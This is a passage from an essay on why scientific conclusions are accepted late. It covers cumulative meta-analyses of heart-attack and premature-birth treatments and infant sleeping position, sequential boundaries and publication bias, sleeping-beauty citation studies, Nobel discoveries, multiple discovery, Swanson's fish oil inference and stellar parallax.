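| 3 | 30 of 300 | 36 of 300 | 0.81 (0.49–1.36) | 0.76 (0.52–1.09) |
| 4 | 45 of 500 | 62 of 500 | 0.70 (0.47–1.05) | 0.73 (0.55–0.96) |
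| 5 | 98 of 1,000 | 128 of 1,000 | 0.74 (0.56–0.98) | 0.73 (0.60–0.89) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The pooled interval excludes 1 after the fourth trial, although the interval from each of the first four trials includes it. Someone reading those trials one at a time might decide that the drug had failed four times. The fifth trial narrows the pooled interval without changing the estimate.

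Something similar happened with beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, given to people who had survived a heart attack. *The lethal consequences of failing to make full use* (Chalmers, 2007) reports that only two of 17 trials were statistically significant individually. But by 1981, when 6,237 patients had taken part, the pooled results were already very hard to explain by chance. Nearly 14,000 more patients took part in later trials, and many of them received a placebo.

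### Streptokinase for heart attacks

Most heart attacks happen when a clot blocks an artery that supplies the heart. Streptokinase dissolves clots, and researchers ran 33 trials of it between 1959 and 1988. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) found that the pooled results showed a clear benefit by 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients. The odds ratio for death was 0.74, with a confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.92. The next 25 trials enrolled another 34,542 patients and hardly changed the estimate. Most of those patients were in two trials, GISSI (1986) and ISIS-2 (1988).

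The 1973 estimate is about 2.7 standard errors from no effect. Assuming the trials were unbiased, that result was roughly 30 times more probable if streptokinase cut the odds of death by a quarter than if it did nothing. A doctor who initially put the odds of such a benefit at 1 to 10 would have raised them to 3 to 1.

The experts who advised other doctors took much longer. *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials* (Antman, Lau and colleagues, 1992), a companion study, compared the pooled results with the advice in review articles and textbook chapters. The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* quotes the main findings. More than half the experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs, even for specific patients, until 13 years after pooling could have shown that they worked. Thirteen years from 1973 is 1986, the year GISSI came out, so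 a single large trial may have persuaded the experts where many small ones had not. For drugs such as aspirin that stop clots from forming, the delay was 10 years. Some experts also kept recommending treatments that did nothing or were probably harmful.

### Infants' sleeping position

Sudden infant death syndrome is the unexpected death of a baby for which doctors can find no cause. In 1944 a pathologist in New York State, Abramson, noted that about two-thirds of babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down. A short-lived campaign against front sleeping followed. In 1945 a paediatrician, Woolley, covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the air they breathed did not lose its oxygen. Woolley also complained that the suffocation theory made parents feel guilty.

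Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) read 83 books and pamphlets on baby care for *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*. A substantial share of those published from 1954 to 1988 favoured putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Benjamin Spock, whose manual sold millions of copies, recommended putting babies on their backs in his 1955 edition and on their fronts in his 1956 edition. He later explained that babies on their backs were more likely to choke on vomit, a claim nobody had tested.

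Gilbert and colleagues also pooled 40 studies that compared babies who had died with healthy babies. By 1970, the pooled odds ratio from the two studies then available was 2.93 (confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47) for death among babies who slept on their fronts rather than their backs. Britain began its national "Back to Sleep" campaign 21 years later, in November 1991. Deaths fell by 50 to 70% in many countries after such campaigns.

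To estimate how many deaths the old advice caused, Gilbert and colleagues assumed that without it the death rate in England and Wales would have stayed at 0.6 per 1,000 births, the rate just after the campaign. That gives 11,000 extra deaths between 1974 and 1991, or nearly 12 a week. They estimated at least 50,000 extra deaths in the United States, Australasia and the rest of Europe. But a review in 1970 could have prevented all of these deaths only if doctors had changed their advice by 1974 and parents had followed it at once.

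The evidence in 1970 was also weaker than the odds ratio suggests. Even without bias, an estimate that uncertain can favour harm over no effect by a likelihood ratio of at most 13. One of the two studies compared the position in which coroners found dead babies with the usual position of living ones. Froggatt, who wrote the other, doubted his own result because it was significant for the babies' usual position but not for the position in which they were found. When Gilbert and colleagues compared sleeping on the front with all other positions combined, the difference became significant only in 1986, after five studies. By then the highest possible likelihood ratio was above 1,000.

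It is therefore easier to defend 1986 than 1970 as the date when the evidence was sufficient for belief. But parents lose almost nothing by turning a baby over, so the threshold for action was very low, and even a likelihood ratio of 5 should have been enough to change the advice or at least prompt new studies. Yet no study of sleeping position came out between 1970 and 1986, although several investigators collected data in those years and published it later. Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026) lists the studies published by 1991, from places as far apart as Ireland, Hong Kong and New Zealand.

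The bad advice may also have made front sleeping look safer than it was. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that careful, better-off parents, whose babies were already at low risk, were the most likely to follow it. The pooled odds ratio for front sleeping was 2.95 in studies published before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones.

### Steroids before premature birth

Many premature babies used to die because their lungs were not ready to breathe air. In the 1960s Graham Liggins, an obstetrician in Auckland, was studying what starts labour in sheep. He noticed that a premature lamb given a steroid hormone before birth was breathing when it should have been dead. He and Ross Howie began a randomised trial in women in 1969. Harding and Crowther (2019) recount in *A history* that *The Lancet* rejected their first report because "it lacked general interest", and another journal published it in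 1972. Among the babies of 282 women, steroid treatment reduced early deaths from 15% to 3%.

Patricia Crowley reviewed four trials in 1981 and twelve in 1989. By 1989 it was clear that the treatment roughly halved the risk of death. According to Chalmers, a cumulative meta-analysis prepared for a conference in 1994 showed there had been little room for doubt for at least 15 years, since about 1979.

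The US National Institutes of Health held that conference in the same month as its panel on ulcers. The conference statement, *Effect of Corticosteroids for Fetal Maturation on Perinatal Outcomes* (1994), cites reports from about 500 hospitals, where only 12 to 18% of women who gave birth to very small premature babies had received steroids. Doctors doubted that the drugs worked and worried about complications. The worry had some basis, because a subgroup of the first trial had suggested that steroids might kill the fetuses of women with high blood pressure. Later trials did not confirm this, and studies that followed children to age 12 found no lasting harm.

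In Australia and New Zealand, most eligible women were already receiving steroids in the 1980s. In Britain and the United States, 10 to 20% were receiving them as late as the early 1990s, according to Harding and Crowther. Doctors in all four countries could read the same trials, so missing data cannot explain the difference. Reynolds and Tansey (2005) report in *Prenatal Corticosteroids for Reducing Morbidity and Mortality after Preterm Birth* that British use stayed low until the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists issued guidelines in 1992. Chalmers has said that tens of thousands of babies suffered and died unnecessarily, though this is a rougher estimate than the one for sleeping position.

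The evidence was less complete for poor countries. Doctors disputed whether steroids saved babies there until a trial led by the World Health Organization found that they did, as AlignMNH's *Antenatal Steroids for Improving Survival of Preterm Babies* reports.

### False alarms

The main objection to these calculated dates is that repeated testing produces false alarms. A single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. If researchers pool the results again after each of ten equal-sized trials, a useless treatment has about a 19% chance of looking significant at least once.

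In 1997 Pogue and Yusuf proposed treating a series of trials as one large trial that somebody keeps checking before it ends. The statistician first calculates how many patients a conclusive answer would need, then demands a much more extreme result while the total is small. If *f* is the fraction of those patients enrolled so far, one common boundary is approximately:

standard errors needed = 2 / √*f*

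With a quarter of the patients, the result must lie 4 standard errors from no effect. With all of them, 2 is enough.

Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, applied a correction of this kind and calculated that a firm answer needed 8,597 patients. The trials of 1973 had 28% of that number, so by the rule above their result had to be about 3.8 standard errors from no effect to be conclusive. It was 2.7. In Boesen and Gluud's analysis, the evidence became conclusive in 1985, after GISSI and ISIS-2 had both started.

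This correction limits false alarms across many treatments. It isn't a direct measure of whether streptokinase probably worked, because a likelihood ratio of 30 is the same however often somebody has checked it. A reader in 1973 could reasonably have thought the drug probably worked, even if it was also reasonable for a regulator who wanted to make few mistakes over a career to wait.

Magnesium is a reason for caution about both. In 1991 Teo and colleagues pooled seven small trials of magnesium injections for heart attacks, with 1,301 patients. They found 25 deaths among patients who received magnesium and 53 among the others. That result lay 3.3 standard errors from no effect, further than the streptokinase result in 1973. In 1992 a trial of 2,316 patients called LIMIT-2 found about a quarter fewer deaths with magnesium. Taken at face value, the two results together were about 180 times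 more probable if magnesium cut the odds of death by a quarter than if it did nothing. But in 1995 the ISIS-4 trial, with 58,050 patients, found that 7.6% of patients died with magnesium and 7.2% without. Supporters of magnesium replied that ISIS-4 had given it too late, but in 2002 a trial of 6,213 patients that gave it early also found no benefit.

The boundary would have helped in 1991, because even if magnesium had needed the same 8,597 patients as streptokinase, its result would have had to lie about 5 standard errors from no effect to cross it. The size of the benefit was another reason for doubt, since treatments for heart attacks seldom halve the number of deaths. *Evidence of surgical outcomes fluctuates over time* notes that significant pooled results have disappeared in other fields too, especially when large, well-designed trials arrive.

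### Trials that nobody published

A result as strong as magnesium's is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to stay unpublished, is a more plausible explanation. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and researchers publish only the trials in which fewer treated patients than untreated ones happened to die. On average, the published results will be 0.8 standard errors better than no effect. Pooling seven such trials of equal size gives a result about 2.1 standard errors from no effect, which looks significant. A sequential boundary allows for chance but not for publication bias, so a long enough series of biased trials will cross it.

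Leaving trials unpublished can also hide harm. In 1980 researchers tested lorcainide, a drug against irregular heartbeats, on patients with heart attacks. Nine patients died on the drug and one on the placebo. If ten deaths fall at random between two equal groups, a split at least that uneven happens about 2% of the time. The researchers attributed the difference to chance, and the company dropped the drug for commercial reasons. The results were not published until 1993, so readers could not have pooled them with other trials before then. Chalmers reports an estimate that, at the peak of their use in the late 1980s, drugs of this class were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year.

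Clarke, Brice and Chalmers (2014), in *Accumulating Research*, collected more than 1,500 cumulative meta-analyses and found early benefits that faded, early failures that reversed and results that stayed stable for years. They cite an analysis of 85,000 meta-analyses in which early trials tended to exaggerate the effects of treatments. Another study they describe found that the pooled estimate typically came within 10% of its final value after four trials, but nobody could tell in advance which estimates would change again. For example, after 16 small trials over 23 years had left it unclear whether steroids helped people with head injuries, a very large trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

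Boesen and Gluud think the early streptokinase trials were too flawed to pool. Some compared the drug with heparin, others with a placebo, glucose or nothing, and several had uncertain randomisation methods. When they included only trials that used a placebo or no treatment as the control, the result was borderline even after GISSI and clear only after ISIS-2. They conclude that neither GISSI nor ISIS-2 was a waste. ISIS-2 also showed that aspirin saved lives and that the two drugs together worked better than either alone, which further pooling of streptokinase trials could not have shown. But Boesen and Gluud did not register their method in advance, and they admit that other reasonable choices could give different results.

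### Failing to add up and failing to act

The table divides each delay at the date of the first published review of the evidence. Until then, the results were in print but nobody had put them together, whereas afterwards any doctor could find the answer in the review.

| Conclusion | Pooling could have shown it | First published review | Advice or practice changed | Years before review | Years after review |
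|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streptokinase saves lives after a heart attack | 1973 | 1982 | 1986 | 9 | 4 |
| Aspirin-like drugs do too | 1976 | 1980 | 1986 | 4 | 6 |
| Front sleeping endangers babies | 1970 | 1988 | 1991 | 18 | 3 |
| Steroids save premature babies | 1979 | 1981 | 1994 | 2 | 13 |

On these dates, failing to add up published results accounts for 33 of the 59 years, and failing to act accounts for 26.

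The failure to combine trial results was mostly an inferential limit, and an odd one, because combining them required neither a new hypothesis nor a link between separate fields. The statistician Karl Pearson had already pooled medical results early in the twentieth century. Researchers did not look back at earlier trials. By 2002 they had run 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in surgery, and Chalmers reports that the share of earlier trials they cited fell from a high of 33% to 10%. Of 77 trial reports published in five leading medical journals in three sample months between 1997 and 2005, only two combined the new results with an updated review of the old ones. Journals played a part. When the report of a heart trial included a meta-analysis in 1986, the *Lancet* promised in an editorial to "lead the opposition" if anybody suggested making that a regular feature.

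Doctors' distrust of pooled results also explains some of the failure to act. In 1985 the ISIS-2 investigators published a review of the streptokinase trials and wrote that no plausible bias could account for the benefit, but they still thought a large trial was necessary to confirm it. That caution looks wiser now than it did in 1992, when Lau and colleagues published their count of the extra patients, because a large trial of magnesium later failed to confirm the benefit found by pooling smaller ones.

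Stricter standards change the division a good deal. If the evidence on streptokinase became sufficient in 1985, reviewers had already pooled it by then, and experts accepted it within about a year. If the evidence on sleeping position became sufficient in 1986, the delay before Britain's campaign was five years instead of 21. The steroid delay is harder to shorten. Even a doctor who waited for Crowley's review of twelve trials had a clear answer in 1989, five years before the American panel met, and doctors in Auckland had by then been giving steroids for most of the decade.

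## How common are long delays?

Continental drift, handwashing and the treatments in the last section are well known partly because recognition came late. Larger samples of papers, prizes and inventions better show how common long delays are. In most of these samples, delays of decades are uncommon, though a few items in each waited far longer than the rest.

### Sleeping beauties

A sleeping beauty is a paper that receives few citations for years and then many. Anthony van Raan introduced the name in 2004 for what Garfield had called delayed recognition. Early searches for such papers depended on arbitrary rules. Garfield allowed a paper no more than 10 citations in its first decade and counted self-citations, which van Raan excluded. Mir and Ausloos applied both rules to Garfield's own 1980 paper on delayed recognition. It fails Garfield's test because it had 21 citations by 1990, 16 of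 them from Garfield himself, but under van Raan's rule it counts as a sleeping beauty whose period of few citations lasted until 2007.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced these cut-offs with a score they called the beauty coefficient. It compares a paper's citations with a straight line that runs from the number in its first year to the number in its best year. For each year up to the best one, calculate:

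(height of the line − citations that year) / (citations that year, or 1 if there were none)

The beauty coefficient is the sum of these yearly figures. The table shows the calculation for an invented paper with 10 citations in its best year.

| Years after publication | Height of the line | Citations | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
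| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

This paper scores 14, while one whose citations rise steadily scores 0. Because of the division, even a little early attention lowers the score a lot.

Ke and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences, and separately for 384,649 physics papers. They found no gap in scores between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, and concluded that late recognition is not exceptional. Chance does not explain the high scores. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among the physics papers, no paper scored above 30, whereas one paper scored 1,722 with its actual citations.

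The distribution has no gaps, but it is very steep. Only about 1% of the 22.4 million papers scored above 33. A paper that nobody cited until its tenth year, when eight others did, would score 36, so even that modest kind of late recognition is rare. Mir and Ausloos describe an earlier count that is compatible with this result. Garfield and Wolfgang Glänzel examined about half a million papers from 1980 and concluded that nearly all significant research attracts plenty of citations within three to five years.

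Physics, chemistry and mathematics produced the most high-scoring papers. The top 15 received few citations for between 46 and 101 years, with a median of 67, but few of them seem to contain conclusions that scientists had wrongly ignored. Karl Pearson's paper of 1901 introduced a way of summarising data with many variables, and a paper of 1958 gave a recipe for graphite oxide. Researchers, often in other fields, began citing these papers heavily when they needed the method or the material. About 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Researchers began citing 13 of the top 15 heavily between 1994 and 2007, which suggests shared causes such as the growth of materials science and of searchable databases.

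One of the 15 is the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. It attracted attention late even though Einstein was already famous. Experiments have since ruled out the kind of fuller theory the three hoped for, so late attention doesn't show that a paper was right.

Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko (2020), in *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective*, looked for late connections between papers. They started with 940 million pairs of papers cited together at least once and kept the 51,613 pairs cited together most often. In 1,196 of these (2.3%), at least ten years passed before joint citations rose sharply, with a median wait of 14 years and a maximum of 38. Only 128 of the 1,267 papers in these pairs were sleeping beauties on their own, so researchers were mostly already using the papers but connected them late. This comes closer to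 an inferential limit, though sometimes nobody had a use for the combination yet. One pair reports measurements of gallium nitride from the early 1970s, long before engineers used it to make bright blue LEDs.

### Mendel

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brünn (now Brno), is the best-known example of a neglected scientist. In 1866 he published the results of crossing pea varieties. In the second generation of one cross he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of nearly 3 to 1. He explained such ratios by supposing that a plant has two hereditary factors for each trait and passes on one of them. Few authors cited him before 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns independently reported the same ratios. But according to Mir and Ausloos, Garfield disputed as early as 1970 that biologists had ignored Mendel, and Wilhelm Focke's survey of plant hybrids had mentioned Mendel's experiments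 in 1881.

Mendel's readers also had reasons to doubt that his rule was general. When he crossed hawkweeds, the hybrids bred true instead of producing his ratios. Nobody knew then that hawkweeds often form seeds without fertilisation. Many traits, such as human height, seem to blend. Biologists described how chromosomes behave when cells divide only after 1866, which gave his factors a possible physical basis. A careful reader in 1870 could have accepted the rule for peas and suspended judgement about heredity in general, which is close to what Stent meant by a premature discovery. The evidence for the general law probably became sufficient much nearer to 1900 than to 1866.

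Citation counts can mislead in other ways. Researchers may learn of a result from a review article and cite the review instead of the original paper, as Kim, Kojaku and Ahn point out in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025). A citation that attacks a paper also counts as much as one that supports it. Wegener had many critics, so a citation count would probably miss the long rejection of continental drift.

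### Surprises in physics

Nobel-winning discoveries can be used to measure more closely the time between observing a phenomenon and explaining it. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (Schindler, 2025) covers 33 discoveries that won the physics prize between 1972 and 2024, each of a new kind of thing or a new property of one. It records when physicists first observed each phenomenon and when somebody first gave an at least partly correct account of it.

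| Order of events | Discoveries | Median wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surprising observation, then the correct account | 19 | 1 year | 13.1 years |
| A prediction, then the observation | 14 | 38 years | 26.9 years |

The waits in the first row were uneven, so the mean is far above the median. The median was 1 year, which means that physicists had a correct account of at least ten of the 19 surprises within a year, including six in the same year. The mean was 13.1 years, which puts the total for all 19 at about 249 years. The ten shortest waits account for at most ten of those years, so the other nine must have averaged about 27 years each.

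The longest wait Schindler mentions is the 46 years it took to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists first observed it in 1911. The explanation depends on quantum mechanics, which wasn't developed until the mid-1920s, so until then nobody could have explained the data without first inventing a new physics.

The waits in the second row happened mostly because the experiments were difficult. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but had to build a giant accelerator to detect it in 2012. In this sample, scientists usually took far longer to get the data to test an idea than to come up with an idea once they had the data.

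Some of the surprises were avoidable. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson accidentally discovered faint microwave radiation that fills the sky. Big bang theorists had been able to explain such radiation since the 1940s, but few physicists took the theory seriously, and Penzias and Wilson did not use it. Measuring the time from observation to explanation misses this kind of delay, in which a theory exists but nobody looks for the evidence.

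Acceptance took longer than explanation. The Nobel Prize came a median of 15.5 years after a surprising discovery was correctly explained, compared with 7 years after a predicted one was observed. Schindler attributes the difference to greater doubt about what had been discovered in the surprising cases. That seems plausible, although deserving candidates also have to wait while others receive the prize.

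The sample is small, with only nineteen prizewinning discoveries from one science, and it makes the record look better than it is because the committee seldom rewards a phenomenon that nobody understands. Schindler found one exception, the high-temperature superconductors discovered in 1986. Physicists now widely regard the first explanation of them as inadequate.

### Ideas behind their time

The economist Alex Tabarrok calls an idea "behind its time" if people could have had it much earlier than they did. His examples include randomised clinical trials and experimental economics. In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, he describes a 2026 attempt by the writer Brian Potter to search for such cases systematically. Potter used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assess whether people could have made a wide range of inventions earlier. For most, the answer was no, and Tabarrok concludes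 that useful technologies usually appear quite quickly once they are possible.

The aeroplane is a typical case. It needed an engine that was powerful for its weight, and such engines appeared around 1880. Powered flight was therefore feasible by the late 1880s, about fifteen years before the Wright brothers flew.

The inventions that came longest after they became possible include reinforced concrete, the stethoscope and general anaesthesia. René Laennec's first stethoscope, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheaf of paper. Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might relieve pain in surgery, but surgeons went on operating on conscious patients until the 1840s. A shortage of data can't explain these delays, since one operation is enough to show that a patient under ether feels no pain, whereas it takes hundreds of patients to show that streptokinase works.

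Potter's method could have produced errors in both directions. The model knew when each invention had appeared, which could have pulled its estimates towards the true date and made the waits look too short. Some waits are also likely to look too long, because a quick look at an invention tends to miss something it depended on. Tabarrok notes that closer study has often made an idea look less overdue. The Roots of Progress gives the example of the electronic computer. ENIAC, an early computer completed in 1945, used more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, and a machine of that size may have been impossible until engineers made tubes more reliable. Someone who knew only that vacuum tubes existed by 1907 might conclude that the computer had waited almost forty years for an insight.

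The historical record is also thinnest for the earliest inventions. Potter left out everything before 1800 from an earlier project, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, partly for this reason. He has published the prompt and the model's full answer for every invention in the 2026 exercise, so historians can check them. Until they do, the results are best read as a first estimate. The results also concern when people could have built something, which depends on materials and demand as well as reasoning.

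### Simultaneous discovery

If most ideas lay within reach for decades before anyone found them, two people would seldom find the same one within months of each other. A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose *n* people search independently, and each has the same small chance *r* of succeeding in any year:

expected wait for the first discovery = 1 / (*n* × *r*)

expected further wait for the second = 1 / ((*n* − 1) × *r*)

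With ten people searching, the wait for the first discovery is nearly equal to the wait between the first and second. The gap between the two discoveries therefore roughly shows how long the idea had been within reach before anyone found it. This estimate fails if interest in a problem suddenly rises, since many people may then solve an old problem at once.

Kim and colleagues describe one of the closest ties, in which two teams announced the same new particle, now called the J/psi, on 11 November 1974. Charles Darwin had the idea of natural selection in 1838 and Alfred Russel Wallace in 1858, so that discovery was less of a tie than its reputation suggests. The model implies that the idea had probably been available for a couple of decades before Darwin had it.

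The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 multiple discoveries, and Dean Simonton later collected 1,434. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined 12,564 influential papers that later authors tended to cite without citing the work those papers had built on. They looked for groups of papers that had displaced the same predecessor, and concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without reaching the same conclusion. A few ideas also had many discoverers while most had few, which is a far more uneven distribution than there would be if every idea were equally ready to be discovered.

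*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton's view that single discoveries are the exceptions and need a special explanation. This view is hard to test because once a result is in print, other researchers have little reason to rediscover it.

Lists of coincidences can't show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that started from all the work in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects would be beaten to their result before they were finished. In structural biology between 1999 and 2017, independent teams worked out closely related structures for 2.9% of proteins. Only about 0.02% of American patents had a rival claim to the same invention.

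Clancy uses these figures to estimate how long an idea would go unpublished if its discoverer dropped it. If someone else has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing it in any given year, the probability that nobody has done so after 20 years is between 54% and 67%, so an ordinary result could easily go unpublished for a generation. Important ideas should reappear sooner because they attract more competition.

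People in different fields also make the same discovery without learning of each other's work. *Re-inventing Willis* traces the history of the branching process, a mathematical model of how a family line grows or dies out. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine Augustin Cournot worked it out between 1845 and 1847. Francis Galton and Henry Watson found it again in the 1870s, and at least five more people or groups did so between 1922 and 1944. Others could have found the idea at any point in this period, but the first rediscovery took almost thirty years.

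### Conclusions nobody has drawn

Taken at face value, these samples suggest that delays as long as those in the famous cases are unusual. Most of the inventions Potter examined came fairly soon after they became feasible, and about half of the prizewinning surprises in physics had a correct explanation within a year. The delays calculated from medical trials look longer, but they come from a handful of prominent treatments. None of the larger samples measures the time from sufficient evidence to acceptance, so they are only a loose guide to how often scientists overlook an answer for decades.

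All of them also leave out delays that have not ended, because a paper, discovery or invention enters the count only once somebody has recognised it. Suppose 100 conclusions could first have been drawn in 1950. For 90 of them, the chance that somebody draws the conclusion is 10% a year, and for the other ten it is 0.5%. By 2026, people would have drawn practically all of the 90 but only about three of the ten. A historian would find 3 slow cases among 93 and put the share at 3%, when the true share is 10%. If the annual chance for the slow cases were lower still, even fewer of them would appear in the record.

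Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades during the Cold War, and the Soviets developed whole areas that the Americans had barely touched. Clancy cites the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who seemed likely to know the answer. When contacts opened up around 1990, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. A 1985 survey of delays in American mathematics could not have counted this work. The hidden results may mostly have been modest, though, since Clancy finds no clear sign that their arrival transformed the quality of mathematics as a whole.

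## When is slow acceptance a limit of inference?

The Soviet results that Diaconis needed already existed, and he only had to hear about them. In other cases nobody has drawn the conclusion, although the observations are published and no rival or employer is obstructing it. People may not have thought of the right hypothesis. They may each know only one piece of the argument, or share a false assumption that leads them from good evidence to the wrong conclusion. They may also trust a pattern of reasoning because it worked last time.

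### An answer missing from the list

Scientists often argue by elimination. They list the possible explanations, rule out all but one and accept the one that remains, which works only if the true explanation was on the list. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem on this difficulty: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" The philosopher Kyle Stanford develops this worry in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), arguing from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, including alternatives that fitted the evidence of the time and that later scientists accepted.

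Inheritance is one of Stanford's main examples. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the eggs and sperm and form the same parts in the offspring. His cousin Francis Galton tested this by transfusing blood between different breeds of rabbit, and their young showed no effect. Darwin answered that he had never said the particles travelled in the blood. Stanford is more interested in an alternative Darwin seems not to have considered, that the same hereditary material could have formed both a father's nose and his son's, with no particles passing from one nose to the other. This account fits most of the family resemblances Darwin wanted to explain as well as his own does.

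Bayes' rule can't make up for a missing hypothesis. Suppose a scientist gives explanation A a probability of two-thirds and explanation B one-third, and then sees a result that had a 10% chance of occurring under A and a 1% chance under B. The probability of A rises to 95%. Now suppose the scientist should have included a third explanation, C, with a starting probability of 10%, leaving 60% for A and 30% for B, and that the result had a 90% chance of occurring under C. After the result, the probability of C is 59% and that of A is 39%. The arithmetic in the first calculation is correct, but the probability it gives for A is more than twice what it should be.

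A cautious reasoner can set aside some probability for explanations that nobody has thought of. But nobody can calculate how likely a result would be under an unspecified explanation, so the reasoner has no principled way to raise or lower that share as evidence comes in. Semmelweis ruled out the atmosphere, fear and the mother's position as causes of childbed fever and settled on decaying matter, but his candidates did not include a living agent that multiplies in the body.

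Stanford's critics doubt that we can infer much about any particular current theory from past failures. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that history does not show that plausible alternatives exist in a given field, but that defenders of current theories still need evidence that there are none. A historian of delays has an easier task, because the missing hypothesis was eventually proposed and has a date. If the recorded evidence favoured it before anyone stated it, the years between the sufficiency date and the hypothesis date show how long a lack of imagination was the obstacle.

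### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago with no medical training, proposed a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome without examining a patient. In this condition the small arteries of the fingers close up in the cold, which turns the fingers white and numb. *EpiphaNet* describes how he found it:

1. He searched the medical literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red cells unusually stiff.
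2. He searched for articles about these properties of blood whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Some reported that eating fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
3. He inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which nobody had suggested.

Swanson called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge". Bekhuis (2006) explains in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* that researchers in the two fields did not know of one another's work, so they did not connect their related published findings. Swanson later linked magnesium to migraine in the same way.

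The inference was easy for anyone who had both sets of articles, but it was weak. Suppose a reader was 90% sure that fish oil thins the blood, 40% sure that thick blood contributes to the attacks and 30% sure that the change was large enough to help. The probability that fish oil works by this route would then be 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 11%. That is a good reason to run a small trial, but not to believe the conclusion.

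A trial soon followed, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), in which DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. They cooled the patients' hands and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish oil group, the median time rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. Among patients who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in 5 of the 11 on fish oil and 1 of the 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

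Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, wrote that the trial supported his argument. The support was modest, since if six such patients had fallen at random among those 20, at least five would have landed in the fish oil group about 12% of the time. Few researchers followed it up. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) found only one other clinical study, which reported no significant effect in patients with a related blood disorder. A later review, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), covered three trials of essential fatty acids and found no significant benefit from any of the supplements it examined. Swanson's hypothesis was sensible and is the best-known example of knowledge overlooked in published literature, but it may be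 false.

Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues call the number of possible links of this kind in the literature "astronomical", and add that the more surprising a proposed link is, the less likely it is to be true. Wren ranked everything that shared terms with Raynaud's in 12.9 million medical records. Fish oil came 1,025th by the number of shared terms and 1,512th by a measure designed to favour specific links. Some of the higher entries were already established, but finding fish oil still depended heavily on Swanson's judgement about which link deserved attention. Saying that the evidence was "there all along" overlooks the thousand or so other links that also seemed to have support.

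### The missing parallax

If the Earth travels round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly during the year, as a tree does when a walker passes it. This shift is called parallax, and no astronomer measured it reliably until 1838. Aristarchus of Samos had proposed in the third century BC that the Earth moves round the Sun. His own account is lost, and Scholz (2022), in *From heliocentrism to epicycles*, takes the most reliable report from Archimedes. According to Archimedes, Aristarchus described the sphere of the stars as so vast that the Earth's orbit was like a point at its centre. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021) infers that Aristarchus already knew the lack of visible parallax was an objection, since stars that far away would shift too little to notice.

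The strength of the objection depended on how far away the stars could reasonably be. Someone who was 99% sure that they lay just beyond Saturn would have thought the missing parallax about a hundred times more likely if the Earth stood still than if it moved. The observation and the geometry were correct, but the assumption about distance made them evidence for the wrong conclusion.

Tycho Brahe, the best observer before the telescope, made the objection much stronger in the late sixteenth century. Graney (2011), in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, reconstructs his argument. Astronomers measure small angles in arcminutes, of which there are 60 in a degree, and arcseconds, of which there are 60 in an arcminute. If a star shifts by a given angle as the Earth crosses from one side of its orbit to the other, then:

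distance of the star = 412,530 / shift in arcseconds

The answer is in units of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Tycho could have detected a shift of about one arcminute. Since he saw none, the stars had to be at least 6,875 units away, whereas Saturn was about 9 units from the Sun. But Tycho also thought he could measure the width of the stars, and at that distance those widths implied enormous bodies:

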